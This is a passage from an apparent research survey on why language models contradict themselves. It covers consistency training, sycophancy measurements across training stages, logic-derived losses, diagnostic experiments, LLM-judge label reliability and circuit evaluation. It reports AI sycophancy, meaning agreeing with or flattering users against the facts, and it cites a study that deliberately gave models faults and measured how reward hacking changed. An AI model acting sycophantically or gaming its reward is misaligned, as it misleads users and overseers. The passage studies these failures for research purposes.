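The lack of comparison between training examples also can't explain why a model contradicts itself on some questions but not others, since it affects all of them. Something else, such as a rare fact or a shortcut, must produce the wrong answer, which the training objective then fails to correct.

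### Three ways to add the constraint

Pres and colleagues combine φ with a pointwise objective, written L(θ), in three ways:

1. A hard constraint: maximise L(θ) subject to E[φ] = 0. This allows only parameters that produce no contradictions. Gradient-based training can't easily enforce such a rule, so developers usually discard inconsistent answers when the model runs.
2. A penalty term: maximise L(θ) + λE[φ]. The number λ sets the cost of a contradiction. Reinforcement learning can apply this penalty by using φ as a reward.
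3. A projection: maximise L(θ) − min KL(*q* ‖ p_θ), where *q* ranges over all the ways of answering that never break the rule. The KL divergence measures how far the model is from *q*. In practice, developers sample groups of answers, keep the consistent ones and fine-tune the model on them.

These formulas follow the explanations in the paper's appendix. In the paper's printed versions, the first formula lacks "= 0" and the third has a plus sign, which would reward a model for moving away from consistent answers.

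The projection also strengthens whichever answers the model already favours. If a model gives each right answer with probability 0.6, both answers are right in 36% of its sampled pairs, both are wrong in 16%, and they contradict each other in 48%. Removing the contradictory pairs leaves a set in which 69% are right. A model that learned to match these pairs would give each right answer 69% of the time and contradict itself in 43% of pairs, and further rounds would bring the contradiction rate towards zero. A model that started at 0.4 would become consistent just as quickly, but it would move towards getting both answers wrong.

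### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. In one form, the model's answer to a factual question shifts with the user's stated opinion. Pres and colleagues treat this as a failure of invariance, because two prompts that ask the same question but reveal different opinions should get equivalent answers.

Scoring conversations separately can miss the problem, because each one may look fine on its own. Many researchers give a more specific explanation: people prefer responses that agree with them, and preference training rewards those responses. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this by measuring three open models after each stage of training. The table gives sycophancy scores in percent.

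| Behaviour | Model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Drops a correct answer | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Drops a correct answer | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Shares the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Shares the user's opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
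| Shares the user's opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Protects the user's self-image | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Protects the user's self-image | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Protects the user's self-image | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Before preference training, the fine-tuned models already had at least 92% of their later sycophancy scores, and preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine cases. The 92% somewhat overstates how much of the sycophancy was already there, because on the opinion test, a model that ignored the user would still agree about half the time if the opinions were balanced. Counting only agreement above 50%, fine-tuned Tülu 3 had 83% of its later score.

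*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 checkpoints, which are versions of models saved at different stages of training, and separates two behaviours with different origins. Even the pretrained models shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and they shifted more when the suggestion was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source. Pretrained models rarely gave up an answer when told "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", but this became more common after later training.

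That second result comes from a different test than the high pretrained scores in the table, which may explain why the two seem to conflict. Yang and colleagues used increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with arguments and citations, and had another model judge the written answers.

Yao and colleagues also measured shifts in probability too small to change the answer. If a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.6 and the suggested one 0.2, its lead is log(0.6/0.2), or 1.10. If the suggestion changes these to 0.45 and 0.35, the lead falls to 0.25. The suggestion's "push" is the size of that fall, 0.85, although the answer stays the same. A model that rarely changes its answer may therefore be as easily influenced as others but start with a larger lead.

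These results weaken the case against preference training in particular, but not against pointwise training, because fine-tuning and pretraining are pointwise too. Some preference methods compare two responses, but only responses to the same prompt.

### Turning a rule of logic into a loss

Li and colleagues tested a penalty for contradictions in 2019, using natural language inference (NLI). One of their rules was that a premise P contradicts a hypothesis H if and only if H contradicts P. To train a model on this rule, they turned it into a loss, a number that training reduces.

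Models give probabilities, so Li and colleagues replaced the operations of logic with arithmetic. If statements A and B have probabilities *a* and *b*, "A and B" becomes *ab*, and "if A then B" becomes min(1, *b*/*a*). Let *c*₁ be the probability of "contradiction" for P and H in their original order, and *c*₂ the probability after swapping them. "If and only if" combines two if-then statements, so the rule becomes:

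min(1, *c*₂/*c*₁) × min(1, *c*₁/*c*₂)

The larger probability divided by the smaller is at least 1, so that factor becomes 1. The product is therefore the smaller probability divided by the larger. Its negative logarithm is the symmetry loss:

L_sym = |log *c*₁ − log *c*₂|

Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 give a loss of log 4, or about 1.39. Equal probabilities give a loss of zero whether or not "contradiction" is the right label, so the loss can be computed on unlabelled sentences.

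The same method turns a labelled example into the rule "the model must predict this label", whose loss is −log of the label's probability. This is the standard training loss. Ordinary training is thus a special case in which every rule concerns a single example. Li and colleagues added the losses together, with weights λ:

L = L_label + λ_sym L_sym + λ_tran L_tran

The last term covers transitivity. The table shows how often versions of BERT broke the rules on new sentences from image captions. "Where it applies" counts only cases that meet the rule's condition. For symmetry, these are the cases where the model predicted a contradiction in at least one order. All figures are percentages.

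| Training | Symmetry, all pairs | Symmetry, where it applies | Transitivity, all triples | Transitivity, where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 19.3 | 59.7 | 4.5 | 15.2 |
| + symmetry loss on the labelled pairs | 6.2 | 28.1 | 3.0 | 11.6 |
| + symmetry loss on 100,000 unlabelled pairs | 1.4 | 26.8 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| + transitivity loss on 100,000 unlabelled triples | 1.1 | 25.5 | 0.6 | 4.2 |

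Adding the symmetry loss hardly changed accuracy on the standard tests, and it improved consistency more than extra labels did. A model trained with the loss and 1% of the labels broke the symmetry rule on 6.1% of pairs, far less often than the ordinary model trained on all the labels.

But the fall from 19.3% to 1.1% overstates the gain in consistency, because the model also predicted "contradiction" less often. In one pair of runs, the share of sentence pairs it labelled "contradiction" in at least one order fell from 26.8% to 5.3%, while the share it labelled "neutral" in both orders rose from 39% to 73%. Many random pairs of captions are probably neutral, so some of this shift may be an improvement, but measuring how much would require correct labels, which these pairs lack.

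The average for transitivity hides a similar problem. When the model predicted that P entails H and that H contradicts Z, it failed to predict that P contradicts Z in 49.6% of cases before the added training and 46.5% afterwards.

### Training models to ignore a cue

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to sycophancy. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), a model first answers a question without the user's opinion, then learns to give that same answer when the opinion is present. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead trains the model so that its hidden states when the opinion is present match those when it is absent.

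The table shows how often models avoided a wrong answer suggested by the user, and their accuracy on MMLU without any suggestion. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Avoided, before | Avoided, BCT | Avoided, ACT | MMLU, before | MMLU, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 65.9 | 66.0 |
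| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 89.1 |

The strongest model had the least room to improve, and its gain under ACT is within the margin of error. The source of the target answers also mattered. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on answers from the older GPT-3.5 instead of its own answers, it avoided the wrong suggestion less often than before, and its MMLU score fell to 66.4%.

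BCT uses a fixed set of answers recorded before training. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, instead have the model keep writing new answers to prompts that contain the opinion. A frozen copy that sees the prompt without the opinion scores each token *y*ₜ:

δₜ = log p(*y*ₜ | with opinion) − log p(*y*ₜ | without opinion)

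If the model gives the suggested option a probability of 0.8 and the frozen copy gives it 0.1, δ is log 8, or about 2.08, and training makes that option less likely. Across three models, the method lowered the rate of sycophantic answers from 15.4% to 8.1%, while training on recorded answers lowered it to 11.2%.

### What a successful fix proves

If a training method reduces contradictions, that doesn't show that its absence caused them, just as a lack of glasses doesn't cause short sight. BCT is also weak evidence against pointwise objectives because its own loss is pointwise. It fine-tunes the model on one prompt and one answer at a time, and the comparison between prompts affects only the choice of answer. Its success suggests that ordinary training with the right examples can also reduce sycophancy.

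Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, applied four consistency training methods, including BCT and ACT, to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The cues were hints such as "I believe the answer is B". As a control, they trained the models on the same answers without any cues. In Gemma, the control produced two thirds of BCT's effect on the cue used in training, which means that much of BCT's benefit did not come from pairing prompts with and without a cue. In Llama, the control made the model follow cues more often.

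The training weakened the cue's effect but did not remove the circuit that carried it. Before training, a few attention heads carried the cue to the answer. After training, Gupta and colleagues reset those heads to the values they had without a cue, which corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors caused by cues. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

It also made the models less responsive to correct hints. On questions that the models got wrong without a cue, correct and incorrect hints lost about the same amount of influence. This is a drawback, since users are sometimes right. Most of the methods also worked much less well when the cue came after the answer options, because the training prompts had always put the cue before them.

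### Consistently wrong answers

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) study what can happen when consistency training is applied to a model that already tends towards a bad answer. They deliberately gave open models one of four faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training, in 602 runs overall. For sycophancy, they fine-tuned the models on conversations in which a user correctly stated the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model agreed. They tested whether the models would also agree with incorrect answers.

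Only 25% of the 174 sycophancy runs reduced sycophancy. On average, ACT increased it by 18.8 percentage points and BCT by 10.0. But ACT reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) by 55.2 points and BCT by 48.5.

These results don't contradict those of Irpan and colleagues, whose models usually answered well when the prompt contained no opinion. Africa and Mani explain that, in their sycophantic models, even the answers used as training targets were often sycophantic. In their experiments, consistency training increased sycophancy by 19.8 points in pretrained Llama 3.1 models but hardly changed it in versions that had already received instruction and preference training. They therefore recommend correcting sycophancy before training for consistency, and testing for it again afterwards.

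### The consistency dilemma

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) compared ten existing models on 12 tests in which each model produces something and then judges it. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" is correct, then answers the new question. If it picks another option, it has been inconsistent. Scores were adjusted so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

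They then measured how often each model repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed as errors. For 440 combinations of a model and a medical concept, such as triage, they fitted this formula:

expected mistake rate = σ(β₀ + β₁*A* + β₂*C*)

*A* is the model's accuracy on ordinary medical exam questions about the concept, *C* is its consistency, and σ again keeps the result between 0 and 1. The estimate for β₂ was 1.116, so a rise of 0.1 in consistency goes with about 12% higher odds of a mistake. The result was statistically significant (p = 0.036) after accounting for correlation between observations from the same model or concept.

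The 440 observations provide less evidence than 440 independent ones would, because the pattern exists only between the ten models, which may differ in many other ways. Within a single model, greater consistency on a concept did not predict more mistakes on it (β₂ fell to 0.147, p = 0.66). Exam accuracy averaged 90%, which makes it hard to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones.

Much of the association also depended on a single test, in which a model gives a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that some models may tend to approve what they see. Such a model would look consistent on many of the tests and might also be more likely to accept a medical mistake. The study is a good reason not to choose a model for its consistency alone, but it doesn't show that making a model more consistent would make it less safe.

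### The cost of checking everything

Most consistency training compares answers in small groups, so it can miss a contradiction that involves more statements than a group contains. For example, any two of these statements can be true together, but all three cannot: "The key is in the drawer or the bag", "The key is not in the drawer" and "The key is not in the bag". A set of 1,000 answers contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and a contradiction may involve more than three statements.

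Checking whether a whole set of statements is consistent means determining whether some assignment of true and false to the basic facts makes every statement true. This is the satisfiability problem, which Stephen Cook proved in 1971 to be NP-complete for statements built with "and", "or" and "not". A program can easily check a proposed assignment, but no known method decides every case in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Such a method would also solve every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. Trying every assignment is hopeless for large sets, since 100 basic facts have about 10³⁰ possible assignments. Developers therefore can't count on a program to verify full consistency.

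This result concerns the hardest cases, but many useful checks are easy. For example, a program can quickly find a loop in a set of "bigger than" answers. The result is also about checking answers rather than giving them. A program that answered every question from one complete description of an imaginary world would never contradict itself. But if the description had to satisfy many rules, finding it could be as hard as the original problem.

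Pres and colleagues propose training on particular relations between questions, without requiring perfect consistency. They argue that judging whether two answers agree is much easier than writing consistent answers. Developers would still have to choose the relations, and a model could still contradict itself in ways those relations don't cover.

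## Finding out which cause is at work

Developers can train a contradiction away without learning what caused it. Finding the cause takes an experiment that changes only one thing, such as the answer format or the number of steps.

The contradiction alone doesn't identify the cause, because a wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. Linguists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that a failure shows a missing ability only if no equally good explanation is compatible with having it. For example, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a pretrained model may fail a test about false beliefs because it can't reply in the required format, even though the probabilities it gives to the possible completions show that it can tell them apart.

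### Repeating, rewording and reformatting the question

The simplest test is to ask the same question many times. If answers to two wordings of a question differ no more often than repeated answers to one wording, random variation is enough to explain the disagreement. One answer per prompt isn't enough to make this comparison. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that differences between runs of the same model accounted for about 11% of the variance in originality and 34% of the variance in the amount of output on creative tasks.

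*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 402 questions, each worded seven ways, and collected five answers to each wording. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. Rewording had the larger effect in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. In the exception, Llama-3.1-8B got about 99% of the questions wrong, so correctness could hardly vary. The measure counts two different wrong answers as agreement, so it misses some contradictions.

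Rewording a question can change the answer for several reasons, but changing only the answer format is a more specific test because the facts and the reasoning stay the same. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) asked models about cause and effect, including cases where the correct answer goes against common sense. The models were almost always right when choosing between A and B, but gave confident wrong answers when they had to reply Yes or No. They had the information, so the fault was in readout.

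A format test should also swap the meanings of the labels. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) changed models' hidden states along a direction linked to their verdict on an answer. The same change favoured the verdict "correct" by 2.39 logits in a Yes/No format and 1.30 in an A/B format, but only 0.46 when A and B swapped meanings. A model's judgment may therefore be strong enough to decide a Yes/No answer but too weak to overcome a preference for one letter.

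### Varying the training data and the number of steps

To test whether an imbalance in the data matters, researchers have to control how often a model sees each fact. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) begins with a model that was asked whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart recorded for Warner Bros. but was not associated with the All-Stars. The model chose Clapton, who was associated with the All-Stars, perhaps because its training text links him more strongly to the record label.

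They then invented 50 pairs of people who had four facts in common, and continued training the last four layers of three models on these facts. They varied how much more often one of the shared facts appeared for one person than for the other. As this imbalance went from zero to its maximum, the models' preference for that person, measured as a difference in log-probability per token, rose from 0.028 to 0.232 in Qwen2.5, from 0.002 to 0.064 in Llama-3.2 and from 0.013 to 0.564 in Ministral-3. This is good evidence that frequency can shift an answer, although the effect in Llama was small.

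Finding a strong association doesn't show that it caused a particular error. When Tong and colleagues blanked out a keyword in real questions, the models' preferences shifted about as much for correct answers (0.500) as for wrong ones (0.453). But pairs of keywords shifted preferences in opposite directions more often when the answer was wrong (19.3% of pairs) than when it was correct (13.7%).

A test for complexity changes the number of steps while keeping the facts and wording the same. Sinha and colleagues did this with a running-total task that gave models every number and the plan. Accuracy declined over many turns, and the temperature setting did not affect the overall trend. The models were much more accurate when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them. Neither missing knowledge nor random sampling can therefore explain the decline.

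The information an experimenter gives a model also limits which failures can appear. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gave models the content of each reasoning step and asked only how the steps depended on each other, so every error was in how the models linked the steps. When the models had to divide the problem into steps themselves, the most common error for eight of the nine was too few steps or a gap in the structure.

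### Replacing internal values

Patching copies activations from a run that gave the right answer into one that gave the wrong answer. If the answer changes, the copied values may contain what was missing, but overwriting values can also change an answer by disrupting the network. *Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026) therefore patches in values from a matching version of the same problem and compares the result with several controls, including these:

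- Change nothing.
- Patch in values from the same version of the problem, which should have no effect.
- Patch in values from a different problem.

An effect supports the proposed cause only if it is clearly larger in the matching run. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) combines patching with controlled data by training models on conflicting facts and testing which components affect the choice between them.

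Internal measurements don't always identify the cause. *Lost with a Map* (2026) examined 687 cases in which a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters left out a requirement from earlier in a conversation. It attributed 230 to weak internal support for the requirement, 38 to confusion about its value and 197 to a failure to use information the model had. The other 222, almost a third, were ambiguous.

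### A hypothetical diagnosis

In this invented example, a model answers Yes to both "Was the Marlow Bridge finished before the Denby Bridge?" and "Was the Denby Bridge finished before the Marlow Bridge?" The famous Marlow Bridge opened in 1931 and the obscure Denby Bridge in 1911, so the first answer is wrong.

The researchers ask each question 100 times. The model answers Yes to the Marlow question 90 times and to the Denby question 95 times, so its answers contradict each other with probability 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05, or 86%. Taking the most common answer to each question would raise the probability to 100%, which rules out random sampling as the main cause.

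Next, they ask for each date separately. The model gives the Marlow date correctly 98 times and the Denby date 6 times. When the prompt supplies both dates, the contradiction rate falls to 1%. It is only 3% when the model has to calculate the Denby date with five additions. The original question needs fewer steps than that, so the number of steps is not the problem.

To test the format, they ask "Which bridge was finished first?" and list the names in both orders. The model names Marlow 92 times out of 100 in either order. Its answers now contradict each other in only about 15% of pairs (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), but its accuracy has fallen from 52.5% to 8%. The Yes/No format accounts for most of the contradictions, but it can't be the reason the model fails to identify the older bridge.

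Finally, they continue training two copies of the model, one on many passages that mention the Denby date but don't compare the bridges, and the other on the same amount of unrelated text. The second copy's answers don't change. The table gives the contradiction rates.

| | Answer Yes or No | Name the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training on unrelated text | 86% | 15% |
| Extra training on the Denby date | 11% | 10% |

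Changing the format lowers the contradiction rate by 71 percentage points and adding the missing date lowers it by 75, but doing both lowers it by only 76. The separate effects add up to 146 points, more than the 86 that could be removed, so it makes no sense to give each cause a percentage share. Frequent contradictions require both the original format and the missing date. Without the date, the model gives a default answer, which is "Yes" in one format and the familiar name in the other, and only "Yes" leads to frequent contradictions.

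The researchers could look for the source of this default by disabling parts of the original model. Suppose that disabling three attention heads reduces the Yes answers to 52 and 51 out of 100, while disabling three random heads leaves them at 89 and 94. The three heads evidently contribute to the tendency to answer Yes. But the contradiction rate falls only to 50%, the rate expected from tossing a coin for each answer, because the model still lacks information about the date.

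None of these tests shows whether training on one example at a time contributed to the inconsistency. Testing that would require training two more copies of the model on the same data, only one of them with a penalty for contradictions.

### When a model labels the failures

Experiments like these take a lot of work, so many researchers instead have a language model read the written reasoning and sort the failures into categories. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, tested how reliable such labels are. Twelve models answered 22 maths word problems, based on only eight templates, in a total of eleven languages. This produced 2,316 usable records. Claude Sonnet 5, the "inspector", judged whether each answer was correct and looked for evidence of three kinds of failure:

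- Compositional Collapse: the model mentions a necessary part of the problem, then drops or misuses it.
- Reasoning Drift: the early steps are correct, but a later error spreads through the rest.
- Format Instability: the response breaks a required format.

A fourth category, Mismodeling, covered everything else. Of the 1,546 failures, 50.1% had evidence for more than one category, almost always Collapse and Drift. The program gave each failure the first label that fitted. Collapse was the most common failure in all 12 models when the program tested for it first, but testing for Drift first made Drift the most common in every model except Claude Sonnet 5, which was grading its own work. Across the six orders that could make a difference, Collapse's share of failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4% on the same evidence.

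Native speakers of the eleven languages then reviewed 179 responses, with Beesetty reviewing those in Telugu. Beesetty measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two raters agreed, and pₑ is the share expected if each rater assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The inspector and the native speakers had a kappa of 0.932 on whether answers were correct.

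The inspector and the native speakers agreed only slightly more than expected by chance on whether a failure was Collapse (kappa = 0.093). Of the 142 responses that the native speakers judged incorrect, both raters applied the label to 38 and neither applied it to 34, so observed agreement (pₒ) was 72/142, or 50.7%. The inspector applied the label to 66.2% of the responses and the native speakers to 36.6%, so chance agreement was 0.662 × 0.366 + 0.338 × 0.634, or 45.7%. Kappa was therefore (0.507 − 0.457)/(1 − 0.457).

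The category might have been too vague for anyone to apply. To test this, Beesetty had a different native speaker of each language label the same 142 responses. The table gives kappa for the responses that both raters in each pair labelled definitely.

| Raters | Responses | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| First and second native speakers | 121 | 0.659 |
| Inspector and first native speakers | 121 | 0.074 |
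| Inspector and second native speakers | 121 | 0.094 |
| Inspector with new prompt and first native speakers | 106 | 0.537 |
| Inspector with new prompt and second native speakers | 106 | 0.636 |
| Inspector with new prompt and original inspector | 106 | 0.197 |

The new prompt gave Claude Sonnet 5 the same instructions the native speakers had received. This raised its agreement with the second group on the same 106 responses from 0.147 to 0.636. The original prompt had defined Collapse more broadly, asked for evidence of every kind of failure, included no example and told the model to judge against the reference answer. Beesetty changed all four at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. The people and the model also saw the same example, so they may have agreed partly because they all interpreted the category as narrowly as the example suggested.

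### Faulty translations and four checks

Some of the disagreement came from the test itself. Two problems asked what percentage of some puppies had spots. In one, the correct answer was 801/900, or 89%, but the Bengali and Chinese translations left out the statement that 702 of the puppies had spots. Without that statement, the text supported an answer of 99/900, or 11%. No model got either problem right in those two languages. The inspector labelled 27 of the 32 reviewed responses as Collapse, while the two groups of native speakers gave that label to 4 and 8.

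This kind of fault can also produce a false contradiction. A model could answer 89% in Italian and 11% in Bengali, even though each answer fitted the text it was given. A program that compared the numbers in each translation found other errors but missed this one, because all the numbers were still there.

The inspector used the Collapse label 1.81 times as often as the first native speakers. Leaving out the two puppy problems in every language reduced the ratio to 1.17. The faulty translations explain only part of the difference, because the inspector also used the label far more often for the puppy problems in languages with intact translations (76% against 28%). But most of those responses were in Telugu, so that comparison depends heavily on Beesetty's judgments.

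Beesetty recommends four checks before comparing models by their types of failure:

1. Change the order in which the program tests the categories. If the most common category changes, report a figure that doesn't depend on the order.
2. Report how many failures fit more than one category.
3. Have people label a sample that includes the hard cases. An early sample from six languages showed almost no difference in how often people and the inspector used the Collapse label, because reviews came back first for the languages in which the models did best.
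4. If a model uses a label more often than people do, find the items responsible before treating the difference as a general bias.

The study covers one set of categories and only eight problem templates. Poor agreement on individual failures also doesn't prove that a ranking of models would change.

*Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (Oladri, Varadaraju Priya and Wu, 2026) shows a similar gap. Two people who applied the study's six categories agreed closely (kappa of 0.906). Two passes by model judges agreed on 71.3% of 600 responses, but on none of the 36 in the category for an early error that spreads. The study also reports that this category shrank from 15.8% of a small model's wrong answers to almost none when the model's weights were compressed, but this finding is weak because it depends on a label the judges could not reproduce.

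Tong and colleagues sort errors into four types but warn that their labels do not identify a unique mechanism. In one set of questions, separate tests had shown that the model had the relevant knowledge, but the researchers still labelled 14.57% of the errors as a lack of knowledge.

### Circuits that miss the errors

Researchers find circuits by intervening on the network, so circuits may seem more reliable than labels. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. In one task, GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, had to complete prompts such as "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The correct answer is Sara. The test compared only the two names, and the model preferred the wrong one on 884 of 100,000 prompts.

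To test each circuit, the researchers left it intact and replaced the outputs of the rest of the model with averages from other prompts. Earlier researchers had found one of the circuits by hand, and three automated methods found the others. The circuits gave the same answer as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. There were only two names to choose from, so a circuit that did not reproduce a mistake must have given the correct answer. Choosing a name at random would have reproduced about half of the mistakes.

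The hand-identified circuit matched about 98.8% of all the model's answers but only 15.2% of its errors. The overall score hides this problem because the model was rarely wrong. The gap persisted when Zhang and colleagues accounted for the fact that errors tend to be close calls, which any small change could reverse. Among errors and correct answers that were equally close, the circuit matched 14.8% of the errors and 94.9% of the correct answers.

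The gap was smaller in some other tasks. On difficult science questions, a circuit with 1% of the connections in Gemma-2 2B matched 80.3% of the model's correct answers and 54.4% of its errors. In a code documentation task, one circuit matched a slightly larger share of the errors (69.4%) than of the correct answers (65.6%).

Making the circuit larger lets it reproduce some of the GPT-2 errors it had missed. Adding 63 combinations of attention head and word position raised the share of errors it reproduced on new prompts from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its match with correct answers fell by only 0.4 points. Random additions of similar size reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. Some of the added heads carried information about the object in the sentence, which should be irrelevant and whose influence the original circuit had left out. Replacing it with the information for "snack" corrected 107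 of the 137 newly reproduced errors.

An explanation of a model's errors must reproduce them, but that is not enough. A simple bias towards the repeated name can also reproduce some of the errors without showing how the model makes them.

These results matter for inconsistency because every contradiction contains at least one wrong answer. Suppose a circuit matches 99% of a model's right answers and 15% of its wrong ones, and the model contradicts itself by answering one of two Yes/No questions correctly and the other incorrectly. If the matches are independent, the circuit reproduces the contradiction in about 15% of such pairs. In about 84%, it answers both questions correctly, which makes the model look more consistent than it is.

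Anyone who claims that a circuit explains an inconsistency should therefore run the circuit on the contradictory questions and check that it gives the same conflicting answers. The judge circuits traced by Feldhus and colleagues passed a different test, which measured how much of the difference between two ratings they could recover. That is evidence that the circuits carry a judgment, but it does not show that they would rate two sentences 3 out of 5 for similarity and then answer "No" when asked whether the sentences are similar.
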